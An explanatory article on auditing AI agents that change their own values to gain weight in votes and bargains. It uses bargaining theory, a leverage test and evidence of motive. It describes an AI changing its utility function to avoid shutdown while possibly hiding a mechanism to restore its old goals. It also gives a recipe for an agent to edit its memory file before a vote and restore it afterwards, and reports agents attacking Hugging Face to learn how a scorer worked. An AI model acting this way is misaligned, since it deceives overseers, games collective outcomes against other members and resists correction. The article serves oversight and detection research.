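# Detecting and auditing AI agents that change their own values to gain weight in collective decisions

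## Collective decisions and how changing one's values can bring more weight

A collective decision turns the preferences of several parties into one outcome, as when a committee ranks grant applications, a board approves a budget, or two firms split the profit of a joint project. A decision rule is any procedure that takes the members' preferences and produces that outcome. Economists have studied since at least the 1970s how a member can often do better under such rules by misstating its preferences than by reporting them honestly.

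An AI agent, a program built around a trained model that carries out tasks with little supervision, may be able to get the same gain another way, by changing its own values. Because it then reports its new values truthfully, a check for lying finds nothing, even though the rule now gives it more influence. A value self-modification is a lasting change in what an agent pursues that the agent itself brings about. An agent's leverage is the extra influence on the outcome that it gets from holding one set of values instead of another. An overseer, the person or body that decides whether an agent may take part and on what terms, therefore has to know both what the agent's values are and how it came to hold them, which is harder than catching lies.

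Detecting and auditing changes in an AI agent's values is worth the effort only if those changes can bring the agent more weight in collective decisions. Under several widely studied decision rules they can, as a short calculation shows.

### Utilities, rules and the disagreement point

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. In the standard form, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers also determine which gambles the agent would take. If an agent gives 1 to its best outcome, 0 to its worst and 0.6 to something in between, it is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Multiplying all the numbers by ten, or adding seven to each, would leave the agent's choices unchanged. So any rule that adds up the utilities of different members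 has to pick a scale for each of them, because their choices don't determine one.

The usual model of bargaining comes from John Nash's 1950 work, which *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out in detail. The model consists of the set of possible agreements, each party's utility for each agreement, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. An agreement requires everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. The Nash rule picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The utilitarian rule instead picks the agreement with the largest sum of gains.

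Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. It never selects an agreement when another available one would help one party and hurt nobody. It treats parties in symmetrical positions alike. Its choice stays the same when agreements that it did not choose become unavailable. It ignores the scale of the utilities, so a party gains nothing by doubling all its numbers. Any leverage an agent gets from the Nash rule must therefore come from the shape of its utility function.

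This rule can matter even if nobody adopts it. Kıbrıs explains that a bargaining rule can be read as a prescription that an arbitrator applies or as a prediction of what rational parties will agree to on their own. To support the predictive reading, he cites a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that when two parties take turns making offers, the division they reach approaches Nash's as both become more patient. Two AI agents negotiating a contract might therefore end up near the Nash solution without an arbitrator.

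### Where AI agents already take part

The clearest case of an AI system with a vote is in Kazakhstan. In autumn 2025 the country's sovereign wealth fund gave a neural network named SKAI a seat and voting rights on its board of directors, as *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025) announced. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), an official account of the first meeting with SKAI present, says that SKAI reported on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge. *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (BAQ.KZ, 2026), a news item on a government briefing, reports that SKAI had taken part in six meetings by January 2026. Each meeting considers three to seven questions, and SKAI gives an opinion on each and votes accordingly. It had voted in favour on almost all of them, as had the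 other directors.

SKAI's legal position is shaky. That same month, TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's financial regulator had told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person may be a director under the law on joint-stock companies. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors*, adds that the notice to the stock exchange described SKAI as an independent director, and that the same law allows challenges to a board's decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a list that includes an appointment from April 2026, still shows SKAI as one of eight members, though the four directors it labels independent are all human.

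Nothing in this record suggests that SKAI has sought or gained leverage. When a board votes unanimously, no single member's vote decides the outcome. In a yes-or-no vote on one item, a member also gains nothing by changing its values, because if it wants the item to pass, its best option is already to vote yes. An adviser that scores several competing projects has much more room to gain influence this way, and the fund is moving toward that kind of role for AI. Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде* reported that the fund's chairman told the government AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, with assistants at work in procurement, investment, finance and four other areas.

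*The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) simulates bargaining using a dataset of more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in economic games. In the bargaining games, two models take turns proposing how to split a sum, and both get zero if they never agree. The simulation adds two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a model to bargain for them, and a regulator who chooses the market rules that produce the fairest outcome. In the main example, Alice's payoff starts at 0.49 and Bob's at 0.50. Alice then makes a new model available. She would use it under the existing rules, and fairness would fall from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator switches to other rules under which fairness is 0.990. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46. Across more than 50,000 simulated games, adding a model often moved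 the two payoffs in opposite directions, and in about a third of those cases neither side used the added model.

The researchers computed these shifts from recorded play. No model deliberately produced them, and Alice is the one who chooses. Her strategy still closely resembles value self-modification, because the outcome depends on what sort of delegate might take part, and a party can gain by changing that.

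### Where an agent's values are stored

Unlike a human director's values, an AI agent's values can be stored in several places, each of which can be edited separately. The weights, the learned numbers that determine how the agent's neural network responds, hold the dispositions that came from training. Changing them usually takes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data and requires hardware and access to the weights. Standing instructions are text that the operator gives the model before every task. A line such as "protect liquidity before growth" functions as a value, and anyone who can edit the file can reverse it in a minute. Memory files are notes that the agent writes for itself and reads in later sessions. Developers intend them mostly for facts, but a note such as "never settle below half" also functions as a value once the agent acts on it.

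SKAI shows how these can be hard to tell apart. It runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. According to the government, Kazakhstan's laws and regulations guide SKAI's work, and the fund uploaded all board documents since 2008 and trained SKAI "accordingly". That wording doesn't make clear whether the documents changed the model's weights or are stored for the model to look up. The difference matters to anyone asking what SKAI values, because past board decisions reflect the priorities of the boards that made them.

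None of these places contains a utility function written out as a list. A utility function summarizes how the whole system chooses, so an edit anywhere that changes those choices also changes the function. An agent with permission to write its own memory can therefore modify its values without a training run.

### Dividing one unit

Agents A and B have to divide one unit of a resource, such as an hour of computing time. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, which each values at 0. If they agree, A values its share x at x^a and B values the rest at (1 − x)^b, where a and b are greater than 0 and at most 1.

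The lower the exponent a, the more cautious A is. With a = 1, twice the share is worth twice as much, so A would need at least a guaranteed half to give up an even chance of everything. With a = 0.5, the first portions count for more than the later ones. A would then accept a guaranteed quarter instead of the same gamble, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5.

Since disagreement is worth 0 to both, the Nash rule picks the x that makes x^a · (1 − x)^b as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a·ln(x) + b·ln(1 − x). The slope of this expression is zero where a/x = b/(1 − x), and solving for x gives

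x = a / (a + b).

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, A gets 0.5/1.5, or one third of the unit. If A then changes itself so that a = 1, it gets half. Judged by A's original values, one third is worth 0.577 and half is worth 0.707, so the change benefits A as much as raising its chance of getting the whole unit from about 58% to about 71%. A's extra share comes entirely from B, whose share drops from two thirds to half.

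The same numbers appear in Kıbrıs's survey as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. The candidate wants a high tariff, and it gets one third when it is cautious and one half when it is not, though it ranks tariffs the same way in both cases. Likewise, A prefers any larger share to any smaller one both before and after the change. Only its choices among gambles change, so an interviewer who asked it to rank shares would get the same answers both times.

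Other bargaining rules respond in the same direction, with different force:

| Rule | What it selects | A's share, a = 0.5 | A's share, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | largest product of gains | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | equal fractions of each party's best possible gain | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Egalitarian | equal gains in raw utility | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The egalitarian rule also responds to the scale of utilities. Kıbrıs starts with two parties who have linear utilities and split evenly, then doubles what every unit is worth to one of them. That party's share falls to a third, because it now needs less to be equally well off. Under a rule that maximizes the plain sum of utilities, the same party would get everything. An agent seeking leverage would therefore have to value each unit less under the egalitarian rule and more under the utilitarian one.

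An agent can also gain a larger share by changing how it values failure. Suppose both exponents are 1, so that A and B split evenly, and A then comes to value a breakdown of the talks at 0.2, perhaps because it has come to like walking away. The Nash rule now maximises (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This is a gain by A's old values as long as the talks succeed. But if B offers less than 0.2, the new A will leave, which the old A would have regretted.

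The idea of editing one's own utility function to exploit a rule came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The essay *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that divides each party's utility by the amount that party would gain from complete control over the other's decisions, and then maximises the sum. One commenter tested it on Alice and Bob, who own one unit each. Alice values every unit equally. Bob does too up to one unit, but he values anything beyond that only a ninth as much, and anything beyond 1.9 units not at all. Full control over Alice would therefore raise Bob's utility by just 0.1, so the rule multiplies his utilities by ten. He ends up with 1.9 of the two units. Another commenter predicted that anyone living under such a rule would benefit from modifying their utility function to attract transfers.

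Bob gains his advantage by being nearly satisfied, whereas under the Nash rule the opposite helps. Whether a change in values brings leverage therefore depends on the decision rule, so an overseer cannot use one list of suspicious values for every rule.

### A vote by summed scores

A well-known solution to the scale problem is to shift and stretch each member's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice and showed that no other rule satisfies them. Members can't gain weight by inflating all their utilities, because the scaling removes the inflation, but they can still change where their middle options lie.

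Three members, X, Y and Z, choose among the options P, Q and R:

| Member | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Z | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Q wins comfortably. It is nobody's worst option, and X and Y both find it tolerable. Now suppose X comes to value Q at 0, no higher than R. Q's total drops to 1.6, and P wins with 1.7. By the agents' original values, the change of winner raises X's score from 0.6 to 1, but lowers Z's from 1 to 0.7 and Y's from 0.6 to 0. The group's total falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

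X does not have to lower its value for Q all the way to 0. Any value below 0.1 is enough to change the result, and at 0.05 X still ranks P before Q before R, as it did originally. A smaller reduction has no effect on the result. If X lowers the value only to 0.3, Q still wins by 1.9 to 1.7. In bargaining, by contrast, every small rise in A's exponent gives A a slightly larger share.

What X did can also be described in a second, mathematically equivalent way. X still values P at 1 and Q at 0.6, but it stops minding R, so R also rises to 0.6. Scaling then lowers Q and R to 0 and keeps P at 1, so X again ends up with 1, 0, 0. Its preference for P over Q used to count for 0.4 of a point and now counts for a full point, because X no longer considers R worse than Q.

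This follows from a feature of the rule that Dhillon and Mertens openly defend. They hold that any measure of how strongly someone prefers one option to another must also refer to other options. An agent can therefore change the strength of that preference by changing how it values the other options. For the same reason, X's utility function cannot show whether X came to value Q less or to mind R less, since both descriptions fit the same choices.

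### What economists have proved about distorted utilities

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied a game in which two agents divide a single good. Each agent declares a utility function, the Nash rule divides the good as if the declarations were true, and each agent then judges its share by its real utility. They found, as Kıbrıs and *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) both report, that an agent does best to declare the least concave utility function it can, whatever the other side declares. A function is concave when extra portions never add more than earlier ones did, and the least concave function of a single good is a straight line, the case of exponent 1 above. If both agents follow this strategy, they split the good equally.

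More generally, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that under the Nash rule, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. The same holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In the division example, A's jump from 0.5 to 1 is the move that Crawford and Varian found best.

The assumptions are strict. There are two agents and one good. Everybody knows that each agent wants more of the good, so an agent can lie only about its attitude to risk. Agents may declare only concave utility functions, which amounts to assuming that nobody would believe an agent that claimed to be risk-seeking.

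Gómez dropped the restriction to concave functions. He argued that an agent willing to misstate its utility has no reason to stop at cautious claims. Without the restriction, there is no longer a single best strategy, and many divisions become equilibria, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its declaration alone. In his version of the game, if the agents' declarations claim too much to be compatible, a coin toss decides who takes everything. One of his examples closely matches A and B. It has two goods, and when the agents divide both in the same proportion, the cautious agent's utility is the square root of its share and the other's is the share itself. With concave declarations, each agent gets half. Without the restriction, the cautious agent may get anything from a quarter to a half. It gets at least a quarter because it values a certain quarter as much as the coin toss. The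 division within that range depends on who moves first, since an agent that can credibly commit to a declaration gets to choose the division.

When there are several goods to divide, agents can also misstate which goods they like. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this for two agents with concave, increasing utility functions, under a class of rules that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. Suppose both agents have equal budgets and each buys what it really likes best at given prices, with neither able to buy more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that any division that clears this market is also an equilibrium of the game in which both agents distort their utilities. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, extended the result to any number of agents and to the rule in the voting example. He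 also gave conditions under which the only other equilibria are ones in which agents randomise. Sobel (2001) is the journal version, under the same title.

These later theorems are about dividing goods. They do not directly cover a vote among three fixed options such as P, Q and R, so the example depends only on its own arithmetic.

Sobel's results are somewhat reassuring because distortion on all sides can still lead to something like a fair market. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, added that a planner could secure such outcomes by accepting only linear declarations. He proved this for any number of agents and for every bargaining rule that wastes nothing and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal, assuming that agents always prefer having some of every good to having none of one. For a case where the parties bargain over a public good and that assumption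 fails, he constructed an equilibrium that wastes possible gains even by the agents' true utilities.

This reassurance also depends on everyone distorting their values. If A and B both start with an exponent of 0.5, they split evenly. If only A can change, it moves to an exponent of 1 and takes two thirds. If B then does the same, they split evenly again, and both have changed their attitude to risk without gaining anything. In a mixed committee of people and editable agents, the people are in B's position when only A can change.

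### Why results about lying apply to an agent that makes the lie true

All these theorems are about agents that misreport their preferences while the preferences themselves stay fixed. The core of the results also applies to an agent that changes its own preferences, because a decision rule uses only the utilities it receives.

A's original utility function is u, and the distorted one is v. A liar keeps u but declares v, while a self-modifier changes u into v and then declares it. The rule receives v in both cases and returns the same outcome, so the liar and the self-modifier gain the same amount, measured by u. Whenever a lie would benefit the agent, the matching change of values would therefore benefit it equally by that measure, provided that the agent can make the change.

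That proviso matters because declaring a function is easy, while becoming an agent that has it may be difficult, and a clumsy edit may miss its target. The effect of a miss depends on the rule. If A aims for exponent 1 and reaches only 0.8, it still receives 44% of the unit, up from the third it started with, but if X aims for 0 on option Q and reaches only 0.3, it gains nothing from having changed its values.

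The equilibrium results apply less cleanly than the one-sided gain to agents that actually change their values. In a game of declarations, every agent keeps judging outcomes by its real utility. An agent that has adopted a new utility function v judges by v from then on, including when it decides whether to change again. Crawford and Varian's and Sobel's results therefore apply if each agent chooses its new values once, while still judging by the old ones. If agents modify themselves repeatedly, the results give no guarantee about where the process ends.

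An agent that changes its own values has two advantages over one that lies about them. First, its claims survive inspection. Lying depends on secrecy, so the models of Sobel and Kıbrıs assume that agents do not know each other's utilities. If B could inspect A directly, a false declaration would fail, but if A has really changed, even a perfect reading of its present values would confirm everything it says. Second, a change of values can serve as a commitment. In Gómez's game, the agent that can bind itself first chooses the division. A statement does not bind A, which can withdraw it when the talks go badly. A lasting change of values that B can verify is much harder to take back. Openness about an agent's current values, which protects against lies, could therefore make a strategic change of values more effective.

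Changing its own values also exposes X to a risk that lying about them does not. Suppose that after the vote X has to choose alone between Q and R. A lying X would pick Q, which it still values at 0.6. The modified X is indifferent and may well pick R, which the old X valued at 0. By the old X's values, that choice would lose 0.6, more than the 0.4 gained in the vote. The risk is smaller when the change is easier to undo, and an edit to a memory file is far easier to undo than a training run.

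## What counts as a change of values made for leverage

In the voting example, X lowered its value for option Q from 0.6 to 0 and so swung the vote to P, its favourite. The example stipulates that X did this on purpose. An overseer of a real committee would know less, perhaps only that X scored Q at 0.6 last month and at 0 today. The same change could have several innocent causes, so a definition has to cover how and why the value changed.

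An agent has changed its values for leverage if it meets three conditions:

1. *Change.* Its values differ from those of a baseline, the earlier version whose values the overseer treats as the original ones.
2. *Authorship.* The agent itself brought the difference about.
3. *Motive.* It made the change, or kept it, because of the effect on the collective outcome.

The table applies them to six ways in which X's score for Q could fall.

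| What happened | Did X's values change? | Did X bring that about? | Was the vote the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X reports 0 but still values Q at 0.6 | No | – | Yes, for the false report |
| X learns that Q will do less than it had thought | No | – | No |
| X reconsiders and cares less about what Q offers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated summarizing distorts X's memory | Yes | Only by accident | No |
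| X's owner retrains it | Yes | No | Perhaps, for the owner |
| X edits its memory so that Q will lose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row meets the definition. The second row is easy to mistake for a change of values, because a project's score reflects both what X cares about and what X believes the project will do. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the AI finds a proof, its behaviour changes but its utility function doesn't.

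Accidental drift can change how strongly an agent prefers one option over another, which is what a summed-score vote rewards. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines goal drift as a shift away from an agent's original instructions through biases that build up in its memory. It also illustrates how the intensity of a stored preference can drift when an agent repeatedly summarizes its notes. If X's memory says "prefers P, finds Q quite acceptable", a summary of a summary might shorten that to "wants P", and X's score for Q would fall sharply without anyone intending it.

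When the owner retrains X, the other members lose as much as if X had changed its own values. An overseer may well want to forbid both, but would have to look in different places for each and hold different parties responsible. In mixed cases, X might persuade its owner to retrain it, or the owner might tell X to get the best result it can and let it edit its own instructions. X counts as the author of the change in both of these cases because it chose the change.

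### When a rational agent would change what it wants

Early work on this question mostly concluded that a rational agent does not change its values. An agent that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and by that standard keeping its current goal is nearly always best. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

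Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the conclusion depends on how the agent scores its plans. In their model, an agent picks an action at each step and also picks the utility function that it will have at the next step. They compared three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Who it assumes will choose later actions | Result |
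|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present self | Adopts a function that gives every outcome top marks |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self | Is indifferent, so may change by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its modified self | Makes only changes that are harmless by its original values |

The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The realistic agent declines because it foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, and it counts the games it would then lose against the change.

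The theorem about realistic agents assumes that what an agent observes in its surroundings cannot depend on changes inside the agent. Everitt and his co-authors call this mainly a technical assumption, but it matters a lot in a collective decision. Suppose X can send the committee any scores it likes. The committee then responds to the scores, which are an ordinary action, so the assumption holds. X has no reason to change its values, because lying wins the same vote and leaves the old values in place for everything X does afterwards.

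Now suppose the committee can read X's values directly, or X's developers have trained it to be so honest that it cannot misreport them. The outcome then depends on what X actually values, so the assumption fails and the theorem no longer applies. A realistic agent may find that changing its values is its best move.

Miller and his co-authors reach a similar view from game theory. They argue that an AI will want to change its utility function if it expects the change to serve its old one better. In their view, this will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its values. Changing its values can then be useful in itself because others respond to the change, which they would not do if the agent kept its values and only behaved differently.

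X gains 0.4 in the vote by making the change, but loses 0.6 if it later chooses alone and picks R over Q. If the chance of that loss is q, the change is worthwhile when 0.6q is less than 0.4, or when q is below two thirds. X can do better by lowering its value for Q only to 0.05. P still wins the vote, and X still picks Q over R in a later choice. The change then leads X to choose worse by its old values only when gambles are involved. The new X would give up a certain Q for a 10% chance of P and a 90% chance of R, a gamble that the old X valued at 0.1, compared with 0.6 for Q.

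Miller and colleagues also describe two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents are like this, they will get nothing. The researchers do not claim to know how a real AI would alter itself for bargaining, and they support their case with argument and invented examples rather than experiments.

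### Values that switch back

In one of those examples, an AI cares only about paperclips, and its programmers become alarmed and may turn it off. The AI considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them and that they would probably realise this. It also considers pretending to change, but judges that they would be too likely to catch it. So it actually changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. This serves its old values, because it couldn't make any paperclips if it were turned off.

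Much later, the AI is powerful enough to do as it likes, and it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. It starts to worry that its earlier self might have hidden a mechanism that would later restore the old values, and perhaps planted false memories to conceal it. The earlier self's best plan would have been to keep its old values, fool people into trusting it and turn on them later. It didn't do that, but hiding such a mechanism would have been almost as good. The AI spends a good deal of computing power searching itself for one.

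A mechanism that restores an agent's old values has to work against the agent's will, because the changed agent doesn't want them back. It also makes changing less useful, because other parties will trust the new values less if they suspect that the old ones may return.

An agent that wants to protect its original goal without hiding anything faces a related problem. The same paper describes a paperclip AI that comes to care about thumbtacks too, as part of an alliance. A third AI then pressures both allies into loving thumbtacks and hating paperclips. The former paperclip AI gains from agreeing, judged by its mixed values, and ends up opposed to its original goal. It could have prevented this if, when it first changed its values, it had also made itself refuse any later change that would be bad by its original values. But any provision that lets the original values override later ones gives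 allies a reason to doubt the new values.

An agent whose values sit partly in a memory file would not need to be superintelligent to do any of this. It could save a copy of the file, edit the original before the vote, and schedule a program to restore the copy the next day. On the day of the vote, it could truthfully say that it now values Q at 0, but any suggestion that this would last would be false. Such a change counts as a value self-modification for as long as the new values govern what the agent does. It deserves more suspicion than a permanent change because the agent avoids most of the disadvantages of living with values it did not originally hold.

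### Agents that already alter themselves

Many current systems meet the authorship condition. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) surveys agents that repeatedly modify their own components, and it counts only changes that are directed, persistent and autonomous. Reflexion and ExpeL qualify because they select what to remember, while an agent that appends every conversation to its memory does not. The survey also includes Self-Rewarding LM, a language model that supplies rewards for its own further training, and Gödel Agent, which redesigns itself. In some of these systems, the agent can rewrite the procedure that decides what to change.

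Such changes can affect what an agent is willing to do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that after a coding agent built up a memory of its past work, its rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45% and the share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another set-up, models with a memory of past successes and failures sometimes behaved unsafely in situations where the same models without the memory never did.

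These published cases are evidence that agents can rewrite themselves in ways that matter, but no agent in them did so to gain weight in a vote or a bargain. The designers wanted agents that got better at their tasks, and the loss of caution was a side effect.

An agent could change its values for leverage without planning to. For example, an agent might negotiate contracts all day and keep whichever notes to itself come before good results. One day it writes "never settle below half". The next few deals go well, so it keeps the note. The agent may never have reasoned about bargaining power, but the note is there because of its effect on the outcomes. The motive condition therefore covers changes that an agent keeps for this reason as well as changes that it plans.

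### The leverage test and its false alarms

An overseer who knows an agent's old and new values can work out what the change was worth to it. The leverage test runs the decision rule with the old values and again with the new ones, holds everybody else's values fixed, and scores both outcomes by the old values. If u is the old utility function and v the new one, then

gain = u(outcome under v) − u(outcome under u).

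X's old values lead to Q, and its new values lead to P. Q scores 0.6 and P scores 1.0 under the old values, so the gain is 0.4. In the division example, agent A became less cautious and raised its share from a third to a half, so its gain is 0.707 − 0.577, or 0.13.

The result depends heavily on the other members' values. If Z had valued P at 0.4 instead of 0.7, X's change would have left Q ahead by 1.6 to 1.4 and the gain would have been zero. X could still have had the same motive and misjudged Z. An overseer who doesn't know the other members' values, or who wants to catch failed attempts, would have to repeat the calculation over a range of plausible committees.

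False alarms are the bigger problem. The calculation doesn't account for who made the change or why, so it gives the same 0.4 for every row of the earlier table in which X's submitted score falls to 0. If X has only learned that Q won't work, the figure is also misleading, because X would have scored Q at 0 under its old values had it known.

Under the Nash bargaining rule, the test would often raise false alarms, because A's share grows with its exponent. If A's attitude to risk drifts at random, and its exponent is as likely to rise as to fall, half of all drifts will increase its share. In a group of a hundred drifting agents and one that changed itself deliberately, the test would flag the deliberate one and about fifty others. Requiring a minimum gain would exclude the smallest drifts, but the test would then miss an agent that changed itself in small steps.

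A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate. A result near zero across many plausible committees is more useful, because it means the change would have given the agent little extra leverage under that rule, whatever its motive.

### Surrogate goals

Some changes of values are meant to affect a bargain without giving the agent a larger share of it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner who lets an AI agent make some decisions. A rival might threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market, so the owner gives the agent an additional goal, called a surrogate goal. The agent is to mind the rival burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds $100 of negative advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn money instead, at the same cost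 and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, the owner loses nothing. The surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the agent really cares about it.

Suppose the advertising would cost the owner $500 in trade and the agent refuses seven threats in ten. If the rival carries out the refused threats, each threat she makes would cost the owner $350 on average. If she threatens to burn money instead, the threats she carries out would cost the owner nothing. The leverage test would flag the agent's change of values because it produces a large gain by the original values. Yet the rival is no worse off, whereas X's move in the vote left Y worse off by 0.6 and Z by 0.3, by their own values. An overseer can catch this difference by scoring the two outcomes for the other parties as well as for the agent.

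The authorship condition already excludes a surrogate goal that the owner installs, as in this study. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, discusses agents that build such goals into their own successors. Those agents would change their successors' values to affect a negotiation. Whether they also gain leverage depends on whether their demands stay the same.

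An agent that adopts a surrogate goal might demand more if it knows a failed negotiation will do it little harm, just as an insured driver has less reason to be careful. The agenda gives two conditions that would rule this out. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had refused to go along with the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known about that refusal beforehand. An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side goes along, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would refuse. The researchers have not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, an agent would probably have to adopt its surrogate goal before making any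 other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from a threat.

The agenda also warns against a flat ban on changes of values. If a developer forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could reach nobody. The proposed remedy is an exception for surrogate goals in that situation. But a surrogate goal is harmless only if the agent's demands stay the same, and an agent with a motive to raise them would decide whether the exception applied. Requiring approval seems the safer rule for a committee or a contract negotiation, where people are available to give it.

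Oesterheld and his co-authors tested whether language models can hold a surrogate goal precisely enough. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally bad for the threatener to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The model can only give in or refuse.

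For each scenario, the researchers compared the model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before they added the surrogate goal with its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They estimated each probability from 20 responses, squared the difference and averaged the squares over the scenarios. A perfect surrogate goal would score zero. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points.

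They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains the surrogate goal and asks the model to adopt it;
- fine-tuning on surrogate threats paired with the responses the model should give;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that contains no mention of surrogate goals;
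- the same procedure with a model that they had fine-tuned for the rewriting.

Fine-tuning came closest to the target, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the plain prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, though GPT-3.5 refused the rewriting step so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for that model.

To look for side effects, the researchers also checked that the models had not started giving in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, and built 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without any threat. The three-step procedure changed behaviour in those scenarios by 1 to 5%, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step procedure.

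The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. An overseer could still use the method to check whether an agent concedes as often after a change of values as it did before. The method would not catch an agent that concedes as often but demands more, because only the threatener makes demands in these scenarios. The three-step procedure also adds another place where an agent's values can be located. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the surrogate goal exists only in the program that passes text from one step to the next.

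### Evidence of motive

Timing is usually the easiest evidence to get. If X's score for Q fell after the committee announced its voting rule and circulated Z's scores, X at least had what it needed to calculate the benefit. But members also hear the arguments about Q during those days, so honest changes of mind are common then too. A sudden change also proves little, since *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes memory-driven changes that set in abruptly after a single incident, with no plan behind them. A score that returns to 0.6 the morning after the vote is much harder to explain innocently.

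Knowing who made the change helps identify who is responsible. If the owner's account started a fine-tuning run, the owner is a more likely suspect. If X wrote the line in its own memory, the owner is less likely to be responsible, but X may not have meant to change its values, because it also writes its own summaries and a careless summary can do the same damage as a deliberate edit.

The most direct evidence would be whether X would have changed under another rule. Suppose the overseer has a copy of X from before the change. It could run duplicates of that copy on the same documents and arguments, telling half that the committee adds up scores and the other half that a lottery will pick one member to choose alone. Under the lottery, only a member's favourite option matters, so X gains nothing by lowering Q. If the copies lower Q much more often under summed scores, the arguments about Q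 can't explain the difference, because all the copies heard the same ones. The overseer would need many runs, since a language model's behaviour varies between them. The test could also fail if X recognised the experiment and behaved the same way under both rules.

Reasoning traces (also called chains of thought), the text that a model writes to itself while working, offer a more direct view of its motives when they are accurate. An incident unrelated to voting shows what investigators can learn from them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*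 (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built in any such check. That false belief would have been very hard to infer from the attack alone. Similarly, a trace could show that X lowered Q to win a vote, even if the change could not affect the vote and the leverage test therefore gave zero.

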